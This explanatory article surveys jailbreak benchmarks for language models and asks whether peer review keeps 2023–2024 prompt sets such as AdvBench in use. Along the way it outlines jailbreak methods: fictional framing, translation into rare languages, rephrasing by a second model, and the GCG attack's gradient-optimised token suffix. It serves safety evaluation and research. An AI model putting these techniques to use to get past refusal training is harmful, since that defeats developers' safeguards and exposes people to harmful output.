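# Peer review and the continued use of old jailbreak benchmarks in AI safety research

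## What is a jailbreak benchmark, and where does peer review come in?

A jailbreak benchmark tests how easily people can get a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. It consists of a fixed list of harmful requests and a method for judging the model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare attacks and to show that a new defence works. The best-known lists date from 2023 and 2024. Papers that use these benchmarks reach readers largely through conferences, where other researchers review each submission and so have some say in which tests authors run.

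### Refusal, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. Developers then train the model further so that it will not reproduce the worst of that material. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prevailing method, which starts from people's preferences between answers. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that score well. After this refusal training, a model will usually decline outright requests for help with a crime.

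A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Early jailbreaks were written by hand and often put the request inside a fictional scenario. Others translate the request into a language that is rare in the training data, or use a second language model to rephrase it until the first one answers. Attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming, and AI companies do it before they release a model. People can only try so many prompts by hand, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gives as the reason for the interest in automated attacks. Automated attacks need a standard set of requests to run on.

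### The parts of a test, and the score

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a jailbreak test as a short series of steps. An attack turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) compares the response with the original request and returns a verdict. A defence changes the target by training it further or placing filters around it. Researchers test new attacks on known models and new defences against known attacks, usually with an existing set of harmful prompts and an existing judge.

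The usual result is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of prompts in the set for which the model gives a response judged harmful. For a set of *n* requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeds on request *i* and 0 if it fails. A high ASR is good news for the author of an attack and bad news for the author of a defence.

The formula leaves open how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a set has five requests, and the attack makes three attempts at each, with 1 marking a response that the judge counts as harmful:

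| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only first attempts count, the attack succeeds on A and D, so the ASR is 2/5, or 40%. If one success in three attempts is enough, the same attack on the same model succeeds on everything except C, so the ASR is 4/5, or 80%.

Some evaluations score one response per test prompt, while others make several attempts and count any success. Mazeika and colleagues use the first method, with the model set to produce its most likely output every time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the second and works out how much it can matter. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance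 of success per attempt therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and it can also change with the choice of judge.

### Four prompt sets from 2023 and 2024

Four public harmful-prompt sets, the "legacy sets" from here on, are at the centre of the dispute: AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

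AdvBench came out in July 2023 as part of a paper on an automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, by Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. GCG adds 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to the end of a harmful request and repeatedly changes them to try to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of single-token swaps, and keeps the best one. The team needed a new benchmark to test GCG because existing adversarial benchmarks tested whether models could be fooled on tasks such as sentiment analysis.

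Zou and colleagues made their own benchmark, AdvBench. They wrote 100 harmful strings and 50 harmful instructions by hand, then gave samples to a model without refusal training and had it generate more. They reported a total of 500 strings and 500 instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the model outputs it word for word, and on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Later papers usually use "AdvBench" to mean the instructions, which cover themes such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination, threats and dangerous or illegal advice. Zou and colleagues presented the benchmark as a way to evaluate their own attack, and wrote that it might need adjusting once developers changed what their models prohibit.

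HarmBench followed in February 2024, from a group that included Zou and was based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed earlier papers on automated red-teaming and found at least nine different evaluation setups, with hardly any overlap in the methods compared. Changing how much the model could write before its response was judged could change the ASR by up to 30%. The group fixed that length, trained a classifier to act as judge, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

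The 510 HarmBench requests also go beyond the AdvBench format. Two hundred are plain instructions modelled on older sets, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 with an image. The HarmBench team added the context to make requests harder to satisfy with a search engine. In a small check, one researcher searched for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and 20 HarmBench requests with context, spending ten minutes on each. The researcher found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. The team set aside 100 of the 510 for development and told users not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410.

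In the same month, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different complaint. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they argued that many jailbreak papers exaggerated their results. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when the Berkeley group tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They blamed the lack of a good standard benchmark and the use of prompt sets with duplicated or unanswerable requests. Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories that every major provider forbids, and an automated judge that gives a refusal zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

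JailbreakBench, from April 2024, is the smallest. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, listed three faults in existing practice: no agreed standard for evaluation, costs and success rates that nobody could compare, and results that nobody could reproduce because authors withheld their prompts or relied on changing commercial models. They released 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 100 harmless requests on matching topics (to catch models that refuse too much), an archive of successful attack prompts and a public leaderboard.

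| Set | Released | Harmful requests | Origin of the requests | Judge supplied or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | July 2023 | 500 instructions, plus 500 strings | Mostly model-written, from human examples | Check for refusal phrases, human judgement where needed |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | 510 | Hand-written, guided by companies' usage policies | Fine-tuned classifier; text matching for copyright |
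| StrongREJECT | February 2024 | 313 | 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sources | Model that scores from 0 to 1 |
| JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 100 | 55% new, 18% from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and a related 2023 competition | Llama-3-70B with a written prompt |

The origins column matters because the three later sets were meant to fix earlier problems, but their makers reused or imitated some of the AdvBench material. A paper that reports results on all four sets has therefore not run four independent tests. Counts also differ slightly, and Souly and colleagues put the number of AdvBench instructions at 520.

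### How a paper gets through review

The main machine-learning venues are three very large conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 meeting and 76,139 reviews, roughly four per submission. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 submissions before a decision, and the acceptance rate among those that reached one was 39%.

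Reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. On ICML's 2026 review form, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then recommend an outcome from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). "Weak evaluation" is among the form's example reasons for recommending a 2, and "limited evaluation" is its example of a flaw in a paper that deserves a 4. The instructions do not specify which benchmarks would make an evaluation strong, so reviewers decide for themselves, and this is the most obvious place where a preference for familiar prompt sets could influence a review.

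Authors can then respond to the reviews. At ICLR, they can upload a revised paper during the discussion period. In the current cycle, for the 2027 meeting, ICLR scheduled this period from 29 October to 11 November. Under ICLR's 2026 guide, reviewers could request extra experiments of limited scope, and a lack of state-of-the-art results was not in itself a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS (2026) does not accept a revised paper at this stage. Authors may report new results in their replies, but the original submission remains the basis for the decision. ICML runs three short rounds: a rebuttal, a reply from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors.

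Two weeks is plenty of time to run an existing list of 100 requests with published code, but very little time to build a new test and check that it works. If a reviewer asks for more evidence, the timetable therefore favours existing prompt sets, whatever the reviewer had in mind.

An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends whether to accept or reject each one. Reviewer scores "are not the only metric," as ICLR put it, and area chairs also consider the authors' response, the discussion and their own reading of the paper. A reviewer's demand for a particular benchmark can therefore lead to a paper's rejection, or the area chair can overrule it.

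ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper that goes through review, including those it rejects. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers only if the authors agree; ICML began doing so in 2025. If a paper was rejected because it lacked a familiar benchmark, its reviews would therefore be public at ICLR but quite possibly not at the other two. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors and reviewers. The organisers then reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal, so readers cannot tell from that year's final scores whether an added experiment changed a reviewer's mind.

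Jailbreak papers also go to the four leading security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their procedures change from year to year, but they generally differ from those of machine-learning conferences in two ways. First, the programme committee, which often reviews papers in more than one submission cycle a year, can often ask for specified changes and check them before accepting a paper. This gives reviewers a more direct way to require an experiment, and authors more time to do it. Second, the full reviews normally stay between the committee and the authors. The IEEE symposium has in recent years printed a short summary of the committee's reasoning with accepted papers, but this leaves out most of what individual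 reviewers asked for. Public reviews therefore provide much more evidence about machine-learning conferences than about security ones.

### Three separate claims

The charge that peer review keeps old jailbreak benchmarks alive combines three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that researchers still mostly use the legacy sets even though newer tests exist. Checking this requires counting papers. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, ran their own experiments on 50 AdvBench requests in an October 2026 paper about the pitfalls of jailbreak testing, but one example doesn't show how common the practice is.

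Another claim is that reviewers cause papers to concentrate on old benchmarks. Counting papers can't establish this, because authors also choose old benchmarks for their ready-made code and for the earlier results they can compare with. Reviews that ask for an old benchmark such as AdvBench by name would be direct evidence, but they wouldn't identify authors who include it because they expect a reviewer to ask. Finding those authors would take a survey or an experiment.

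The last claim is that relying on old benchmarks damages results. Age alone does not make a test bad, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench were meant to provide shared tests. The claim therefore needs separate evidence, such as a finding that strong and weak defences now get similar scores, or that developers have trained on the test requests. Even if the damage is real, reviewers may not be the cause, in which case new instructions to reviewers would do little to fix it.

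## How much of the research rests on a few old prompt sets?

Nearly two-thirds of a group of well-known jailbreak studies from 2023 and 2024 tested their attacks on all or part of AdvBench. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use it, some on the grounds that other papers do, but nobody seems to have published a count for those years. Broader surveys of safety data give some background, mainly on how many alternatives researchers had and how much of the newer data came from older sets.

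### What developers report when they release a model

The broadest survey, *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. It covers much more than jailbreaks, including social bias, toxic language and flattery. The group listed 44 datasets on a website in January 2024, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the last 49 by following up references. Every dataset had to consist of text, be free to download and have come out before 17 December 2024. Since August 2023 they had recorded 13 datasets aimed specifically at drawing unsafe answers from models trained to refuse.

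Researchers had many datasets to choose from. They published nine of the 144 by the end of 2020, 33 in 2021 and 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

Developers drew on very few of them. Röttger and colleagues took the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that runs on users' votes, as it stood in July 2024. These models came from 29 separate releases, and the group checked what each developer had published about safety tests. Thirteen releases came with results on at least one open safety dataset. Between them they used 14 datasets, six of which turned up only once. The five most popular were:

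| Dataset | Year | What it tests | Releases that reported it (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | Whether a model repeats common falsehoods | 8 |
| BBQ | 2022 | Social bias in answers to questions | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 2022 | Responses to varied red-team attacks | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 2022 | Toxic language in text completions | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | Toxic language in text completions | 3 |

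More than two-thirds of the catalogue dates from 2023 or later, yet none of these five does.

This is only indirect evidence about jailbreak papers. None of the legacy sets made the top five, and HarmBench had been out for just five months when the group looked. Developers also do much of their testing in private, and 11 of the 16 releases with any numerical safety result relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Röttger and colleagues criticized ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts because both have a model continue a snippet of text, which is not how people use a chatbot. They did not object to old datasets as such.

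### What jailbreak papers use

For jailbreak research itself, the best data sit in an appendix. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, examined 37 jailbreak studies from 2022 onwards. They picked studies with many citations (197 on average) or a place at a leading security or AI venue. Their main aim was to build a new benchmark, which they presented at ICLR 2026, but along the way they listed the prompts and the judge that each study had used. Counting the prompt sets for 36 of the studies gives this:

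| Prompt set | Studies that used it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| AdvBench, no subset specified | 14 |
| AdvBench, a subset of 50 to 100 requests | 9 |
| A set made by the study's own authors | 10 |
| HarmBench | 2 |
| JailbreakBench | 2 |
| StrongREJECT | 1 |

Some studies appear in more than one row because they used more than one set, and the table omits a few smaller sets. Of the 36 studies, 23 (64%) used AdvBench, either in full or as a subset. Only four studies used any of the other three legacy sets, and three of those four also used AdvBench.

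This high concentration is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the other three legacy sets only appeared in 2024, so a team that finished its experiments in 2023 could not have used them. AdvBench was itself new for much of that period. Lock-in means that researchers keep using a benchmark because others use it, even after better ones exist. Showing it would require counting papers written once the alternatives were well established.

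The selection also favours AdvBench a little. Papers need time to collect citations, so a sample of highly cited papers leans towards early ones, and the study that introduced AdvBench is itself on the list. All the entries are attack methods, so defences are left out. The 37 studies are also a small part of the literature. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found 246 papers on jailbreaks from the two years up to November 2024 in four curated reading lists on GitHub, excluding surveys and benchmark papers. Those lists, too, favour work that people had already noticed.

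In an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues noted that most work still used AdvBench despite newer datasets. They guessed that researchers felt obliged to match earlier papers so that results could be compared, but they had no data on researchers' reasons.

### What 5,700 citations can show

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports a much larger number. According to Google Scholar, more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench and the main sets derived from them. The derived sets include StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and two other collections of harmful prompts from 2024, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench.

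The figure gives a fair idea of how well known these sets are, but it is a poor measure of how much they are used, mostly because researchers cite AdvBench by citing the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues. They also cite that paper when they use GCG, try to defend against it or need a reference for the claim that jailbreaks exist, and Google Scholar counts all these citations together.

The other sets have a milder version of the same problem, because they came with judges and code as well as requests. One of the studies on the *GuidedBench* list scored its results with the StrongREJECT judge but took its requests from HarmBench, so it would count as a StrongREJECT citation without having used any StrongREJECT prompts. Reviews also cite the sets without using their prompts. Röttger and colleagues cite both HarmBench and StrongREJECT but tested no models.

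Papers can also credit a prompt set to the wrong source. Huang and colleagues took some of their questions from AdvBench but credited the benchmark to a 2022 paper by a different group. Their paper still appears among those citing Zou and colleagues, but only because it discusses GCG elsewhere.

Some papers may also have been counted more than once. Google Scholar reports citations separately for each work, so a paper that cites AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench could be counted three times in a simple total. Golchin and Wetter describe their figure as a number of papers but do not explain how they handled the overlap.

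Most importantly, nobody can turn 5,700 citations into a share or a trend without knowing how many papers ran a jailbreak test each year. Chu and colleagues put the number of papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's launch at nearly 50,000, but most of those were on subjects where a harmful-prompt set would be no use. The same caution applies to Chu and colleagues' own analysis of why some benchmarks catch on, which used citations as a stand-in for adoption.

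### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Some papers continued to use AdvBench after rival benchmarks appeared. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (October 2025) uses all 520 AdvBench instructions, on the grounds that recent jailbreak studies either rely on AdvBench or build very similar datasets.

*For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) uses 50 AdvBench requests as its main test and cites four references to support describing this subset as "widely adopted in prior jailbreak research". The paper also says that the subset allows direct comparison with existing methods, and that 50 requests are a compromise between coverage and the effort of running the experiments. A second test on 80 HarmBench requests checks whether the conclusions hold on another benchmark.

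Research on defences uses the same sets. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026) uses four "established safety benchmarks". Three of them, AdvBench, HarmBench and SG-Bench, are lists of harmful requests. The fourth, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless questions.

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench had been available for between a year and a half and almost three years when these papers came out. Part of the reason given in the two attack papers for using AdvBench is that other researchers use it, which is close to the definition of lock-in. The reason is a fairly reasonable one, because a new attack has to be compared with older ones. If the older results are on AdvBench, a team that uses a different benchmark must rerun every earlier attack.

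These papers are on this list because they use AdvBench, so they can't show whether most current jailbreak papers use it or only a shrinking minority do.

Someone could measure this without much difficulty by drawing jailbreak papers at random from each year's conferences and recording which prompt sets they used, how many requests they took from each, and which set carried the main result. The last detail is needed because a simple tally of names would count *For Research Purpose Only* once for AdvBench and once for HarmBench, although its main comparisons all use AdvBench.

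### A crowded field with little in common

The field arguably has the opposite problem, with too many tests and too little agreement. Chu and colleagues found 12 separate benchmark papers on jailbreaks in less than two years. In the *GuidedBench* list, ten of the 36 studies used prompts that their own authors had put together. Röttger and colleagues looked at nine popular benchmark suites, which run a model through many tests at once. The suites used 26 open safety datasets between them, and 17 of those appeared in only one suite. The group called current practice "highly idiosyncratic" and asked for more standardisation.

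Papers that name the same set often use different subsets of it. The February 2026 defence paper used 300 of the 510 HarmBench requests, and *For Research Purpose Only* used 80. The AdvBench subsets in the *GuidedBench* list contain 50, 64 or 100 requests.

The tally from that list gives a rough idea of what this does to comparisons. If two of the 36 studies are picked at random, the chance that both used AdvBench in some form is

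$$\frac{23}{36} \times \frac{22}{35} \approx 40\%$$

The chance that both used it with no subset specified is

$$\frac{14}{36} \times \frac{13}{35} \approx 14\%$$

So AdvBench can be far ahead of every rival while most pairs of studies still have no common test on the full set.

Methods of judging answers vary even more. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024. They counted judging methods, not prompt sets, so their review can't be used to check the figure for AdvBench. The most common method, asking a commercial chatbot such as GPT-4 to judge the answer, made up about a third of the uses they recorded. Searching the answer for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" came second, at 23.1%. Even this simple check varied, because each team drew up its own list of phrases.

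*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project presented at ICML, illustrates the result with two published attacks. One had a reported ASR of 82.2% on AdvBench requests put to GPT-4, and the other had a reported ASR of 88.0% on JailbreakBench requests put to GPT-4o, a later model. The second attack may be stronger, or it may have faced an easier test, and the two numbers don't show which.

### New sets made from old ones

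Concentration and fragmentation can coexist partly because many new datasets contain old material. Of the 59 safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued for 2024, ten consist entirely of samples from earlier datasets and another 24 do so in part. Together these make up 58% of the year's datasets, up from 23% (10 of 43) in 2023. Röttger and colleagues saw the increase as a sign that the field was maturing. We can't tell from their figures how often the borrowed material was AdvBench, because they cover every kind of safety dataset.

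Borrowing is easier to trace among jailbreak sets. The legacy sets already share some requests, and Golchin and Wetter describe AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for later collections. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), one team built AdvBench-M, a benchmark for models that accept images, by sorting the 2023 AdvBench requests into eight categories, such as explosives and self-harm, and pairing each with a matching picture.

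Borrowing prompts from existing benchmarks adds more named benchmarks than independent sources of requests. For example, the February 2026 defence paper uses three harmful-prompt sets: AdvBench, HarmBench and SG-Bench. Golchin and Wetter class SG-Bench as a derivative of the AdvBench and HarmBench family, which would mean the three sets are not separate checks.

Researchers sometimes change old requests heavily before reusing them. Huang and colleagues started with 1,823 questions from six existing datasets, including all four legacy sets, and kept 200. They removed questions that models would answer without a jailbreak, questions too vague to have a clear answer, and questions that sounded criminal only because of a word like "illegally". They then reworded most of the rest. A set made this way derives partly from AdvBench, but a model's score on one need not predict its score on the other.

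If benchmarks are counted by name, *GuidedBench* and AdvBench-M both count as new. Measuring how far researchers have moved away from the 2023 requests would require comparing the sets request by request. Even in *GuidedBench*, the origin of a request is hard to trace, because an AdvBench request could have entered the initial pool either directly or through StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench.

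## Do reviewers ask for the old prompt sets?

Reviewers may help keep AdvBench and the other legacy sets in use, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Studies of peer review show that machine-learning reviewers often complain about weak comparisons and too few datasets, but those studies cover papers on every subject and do not record which datasets the reviewers wanted. For jailbreak papers, the only evidence is a few individual cases.

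### How reviewers could keep a prompt set in use

Suppose a team invents a new attack and tests it on a prompt set released this year. The case against reviewers runs as follows:

1. A reviewer wants to know whether the attack beats earlier ones and asks for a comparison.
2. Many of the earlier attacks have published results on AdvBench, so the team runs its own attack on AdvBench.
3. The team adds the results to the paper, because it thinks the reviewer might otherwise recommend rejection.
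4. The conference accepts the paper, and the next team has one more AdvBench result to compare with.

After a few rounds of this, teams would start to include AdvBench because they expected reviewers to ask for it, and the requests would no longer appear in the reviews.

Recent papers reuse prompt sets from earlier ones, as *For Research Purpose Only* does with AdvBench. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all against the same ten models, with AdvBench as the fixed dataset, so that the success rates would be comparable. Anyone who wants to compare a new attack with those 30 now has a good reason to use AdvBench too.

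*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests combinations of defences, shows that researchers can keep using an old prompt set while knowing its faults. The paper compares AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench with newer alternatives and accepts that critics' concerns about data quality are valid. In its experiments, models gave harmful answers to some JailbreakBench requests without any attack, possibly because developers' current policies no longer forbid those requests. The paper argues that it does not need to settle exactly which requests are harmful, because it only ranks attacks and defences against each other.

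All of these choices can be explained without reviewers. Readers also want comparisons, so a team that published only on its own website might still pick AdvBench. The papers give comparison and common practice as their reasons, but a team worried mainly about reviewers would be unlikely to say so in print.

### What reviewers complain about

The largest body of evidence on what reviewers want comes from ICLR. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to the 2024 and 2025 meetings. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had GPT-4o label every criticism in the reviews using a fixed list of categories, such as novelty, experiments and writing. On a small validation set, the model's labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

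In the experiments category, reviewers' most common complaints included weak or missing baselines (the earlier methods that a new one has to beat) and too few datasets. They also often complained about missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and results that would be hard to reproduce.

The top two complaints on that list could have opposite effects on a jailbreak paper. A request for more baselines gives researchers a reason to use AdvBench, because many of the older results were reported on it. But a paper tested only on AdvBench is likely to draw complaints about too few datasets. Researchers could respond by adding HarmBench or a dataset from 2026.

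The labels cannot show which of these happens more often. Kargaran and colleagues had a label for too few datasets, but none for a missing standard benchmark or an outdated one. They also did not separate jailbreak papers from other ICLR papers.

### What the weights mean

Kargaran and colleagues then looked at which complaints went with low scores. They sorted the reviews into four classes by the rating each reviewer gave before the authors replied: low (1 or 3), just below the line (5), just above it (6) and high (8 or 10). They fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a review belongs to each class *k*:

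$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\left(a_k + \sum_j b_{kj}x_j\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(a_m + \sum_j b_{mj}x_j\right)}$$

Here *x*ⱼ measures some feature of the review, such as complaints about novelty or the length of the section on weaknesses. The coefficient *b*ₖⱼ is positive if that feature makes class *k* more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Each feature therefore has four coefficients, one per class. Kargaran and colleagues ignored the signs and averaged the sizes, so invented coefficients of +0.6, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.6 would give a weight of 0.45. Some of the actual weights were:

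| Feature of the review | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Complaints about novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Complaints about experiments and evaluation | 0.32 |
| Length of the section on weaknesses | 0.25 |
| Complaints about methodology | 0.23 |
| Complaints about motivation | 0.20 |
| Praise for experiments and evaluation | 0.18 |

If the group scaled the features in the usual way, one unit is one standard deviation. A one-unit rise in a feature then multiplies or divides the numerator of the formula for a typical class by about 1.4 if the feature's weight is 0.32, and by about 1.6 if it is 0.47. A weight of 0.32 does not mean that a complaint about experiments lowers a paper's score by 0.32 points, or that such complaints explain 32% of the score.

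Kargaran and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A poor paper tends to get both low scores and many complaints, and a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may go looking for reasons. The model was also only moderately good at predicting scores. Its macro-averaged F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.43 with only the word counts and 0.49 with every feature included, so what reviewers complained about added fairly little to the prediction once the model had the length of their reviews.

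The figure for experiments also combines about a dozen kinds of complaint, from missing baselines to a lack of significance tests, so the weight for missing datasets alone could be much higher or lower.

If the ranking does reflect what reviewers care about, authors should worry more about novelty than about their choice of benchmark. A paper whose only contribution is a slightly higher success rate on a familiar list would be at a disadvantage. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, likened roughly this sort of work to the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Authors could still feel pressure over benchmarks, because a missing comparison could get a borderline paper rejected.

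### Do authors do what reviewers ask?

Authors have a motive to comply with reviewers' requests. Kargaran and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, 23% of review scores rose after the reviews came out and about 1% fell. The conference accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same. The papers that rose had started from a higher average (5.2 compared with 4.3), so much of that gap probably has nothing to do with the authors' replies. But the discussion does change the ranking of papers near the acceptance cutoff. ICLR accepted about 30% of papers, and nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the discussion had dropped out of it afterwards.

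It is less clear that new experiments change reviewers' minds. Kargaran and colleagues also had a model label the authors' replies, and replies backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague ones were not. However, the evidence label also covered replies that pointed to a table already in the paper or cited someone else's work. The estimates were unstable, and replies that agreed or disagreed with the reviewer without giving a reason were also associated with higher scores. The strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores.

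An older study looked at what authors went on to change. D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *ARIES*, went through 42 reviews of computer-science papers on OpenReview by hand, picked out each comment that called for some action, and checked whether the authors had revised the paper to deal with it. They sorted 182 of the comments by type:

| What the reviewer wanted | Share of comments | Share met by a revision |
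|---|---|---|
| Explain a detail | 42% | 39% |
| Compare with a baseline from earlier work | 14% | 32% |
| Report another metric or analysis | 10% | 39% |
| Apply the method to another dataset or task | 8% | 33% |
| Use an earlier method to improve the new one | 8% | 33% |
| Remove something | 8% | 50% |
| Define a term | 7% | 47% |
| Discuss a related paper | 7% | 67% |

Authors were least likely to act on requests for another baseline, another dataset or a change to the method. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest this is probably because such requests can take a lot of extra experimental work. This counts against the idea that authors add whatever reviewers want. But the numbers are tiny. The figure for datasets rests on about 15 comments (8% of 182), of which authors met around five. Authors also dealt with 28% of all comments in their replies without changing the paper, and the table lists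 those as unmet.

The collection dates from 2023, so it is very unlikely to include reviews that mention the legacy sets. Researchers might well comply with a request for AdvBench more often than with the average request for a dataset, since the prompts are free and a team can run them with code it already has.

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people through the ICLR 2025 mailing list. About 33% agreed that, compared with closed reviewing, open reviewing compels authors to do unnecessary extra analyses or experiments during the discussion, and 29% disagreed. There was no clear difference between junior and senior researchers.

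This question compares two systems, so the answers are easy to misread. Someone who runs needless experiments for every conference, open or closed, could reasonably disagree with the statement. The question also didn't ask what the experiments were, so an unwanted AdvBench table would count the same as an unwanted ablation.

In the written comments, thirty-six people said that ICLR's discussion period caused them extra work or stress. They generally blamed its format, which lets both sides keep replying for about two weeks, and not the public's access to the reviews. Many respondents wanted a single round. Under the current format, a reviewer who has received one new experiment can ask for another.

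### What conferences tell reviewers to look for

Official guidelines do not seem to be the source of any demand for AdvBench. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, compiled ten main criteria from 13 sets of guidelines, including those of ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML, the security conference CCS and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences. The criteria include soundness, novelty, reproducibility and clarity, but not results on a standard benchmark or beating the best earlier method.

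The closest item is whether a paper's methods and experiments are adequate. Wang and colleagues note that the answer depends partly on the field's standards and the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer of jailbreak papers would most naturally learn those standards from other jailbreak papers, many of which use AdvBench. The reviewer could therefore come to expect AdvBench even if no conference has asked for it.

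ICLR's 2026 rules on state-of-the-art results and extra experiments also would not have stopped a reviewer from asking for AdvBench. The team would not have to outperform other methods, and running a few hundred existing prompts is a small experiment.

Security conferences reveal less about what their reviewers asked for, but one published decision includes a committee's reasons for accepting a paper. *SoK* (2026), from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, compares 13 attacks and five defences using 200 requests from HarmBench. The programme committee said it accepted the paper because it organised an established field, offered a structured way to evaluate attacks and defences, and included comprehensive experiments. The committee neither praised nor criticised the use of HarmBench.

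An appendix to the same paper repeats some of the tests on new requests, chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench. The committee's summary doesn't make clear whether a sceptical reviewer asked for this or the team thought of it unprompted.

### Cases from jailbreak research

Reviews of individual jailbreak papers would be better evidence than guidelines. Wang and colleagues reproduce the reviews of one such paper, which ICLR rejected in 2025. They were studying peer review in general and chose the paper because its reviewers disagreed, with scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. The reviewers' requests included tests on more models and a fuller release of the data. Both are requests for better evidence, and an author could meet either one without using an old prompt set. A single paper chosen this way cannot show how common such requests are, or how rare requests for AdvBench might be.

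The same case shows why it is hard to infer a reviewer's motives from a review. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the text of each review without its score and asked it to infer the best-fitting rating. It inferred a 6 for the reviewer who had given a 3. The model may have misjudged the review, or the reviewer may have had doubts they did not write down. Either way, a review that asks for AdvBench would not prove that the missing results lowered the score.

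Reviewers are evidently willing to accept criticism of the old benchmarks. *GuidedBench*, by Huang and colleagues, which ICLR accepted for 2026, sets out to explain why existing jailbreak benchmarks fail to measure attacks accurately. Its acceptance counts against the claim that reviewers defend the old sets out of loyalty, but less against the milder claim that they expect to see those sets in papers about attacks and defences. Reviewers of a new benchmark have to judge whether it improves on the old ones, so they can hardly object to the comparison.

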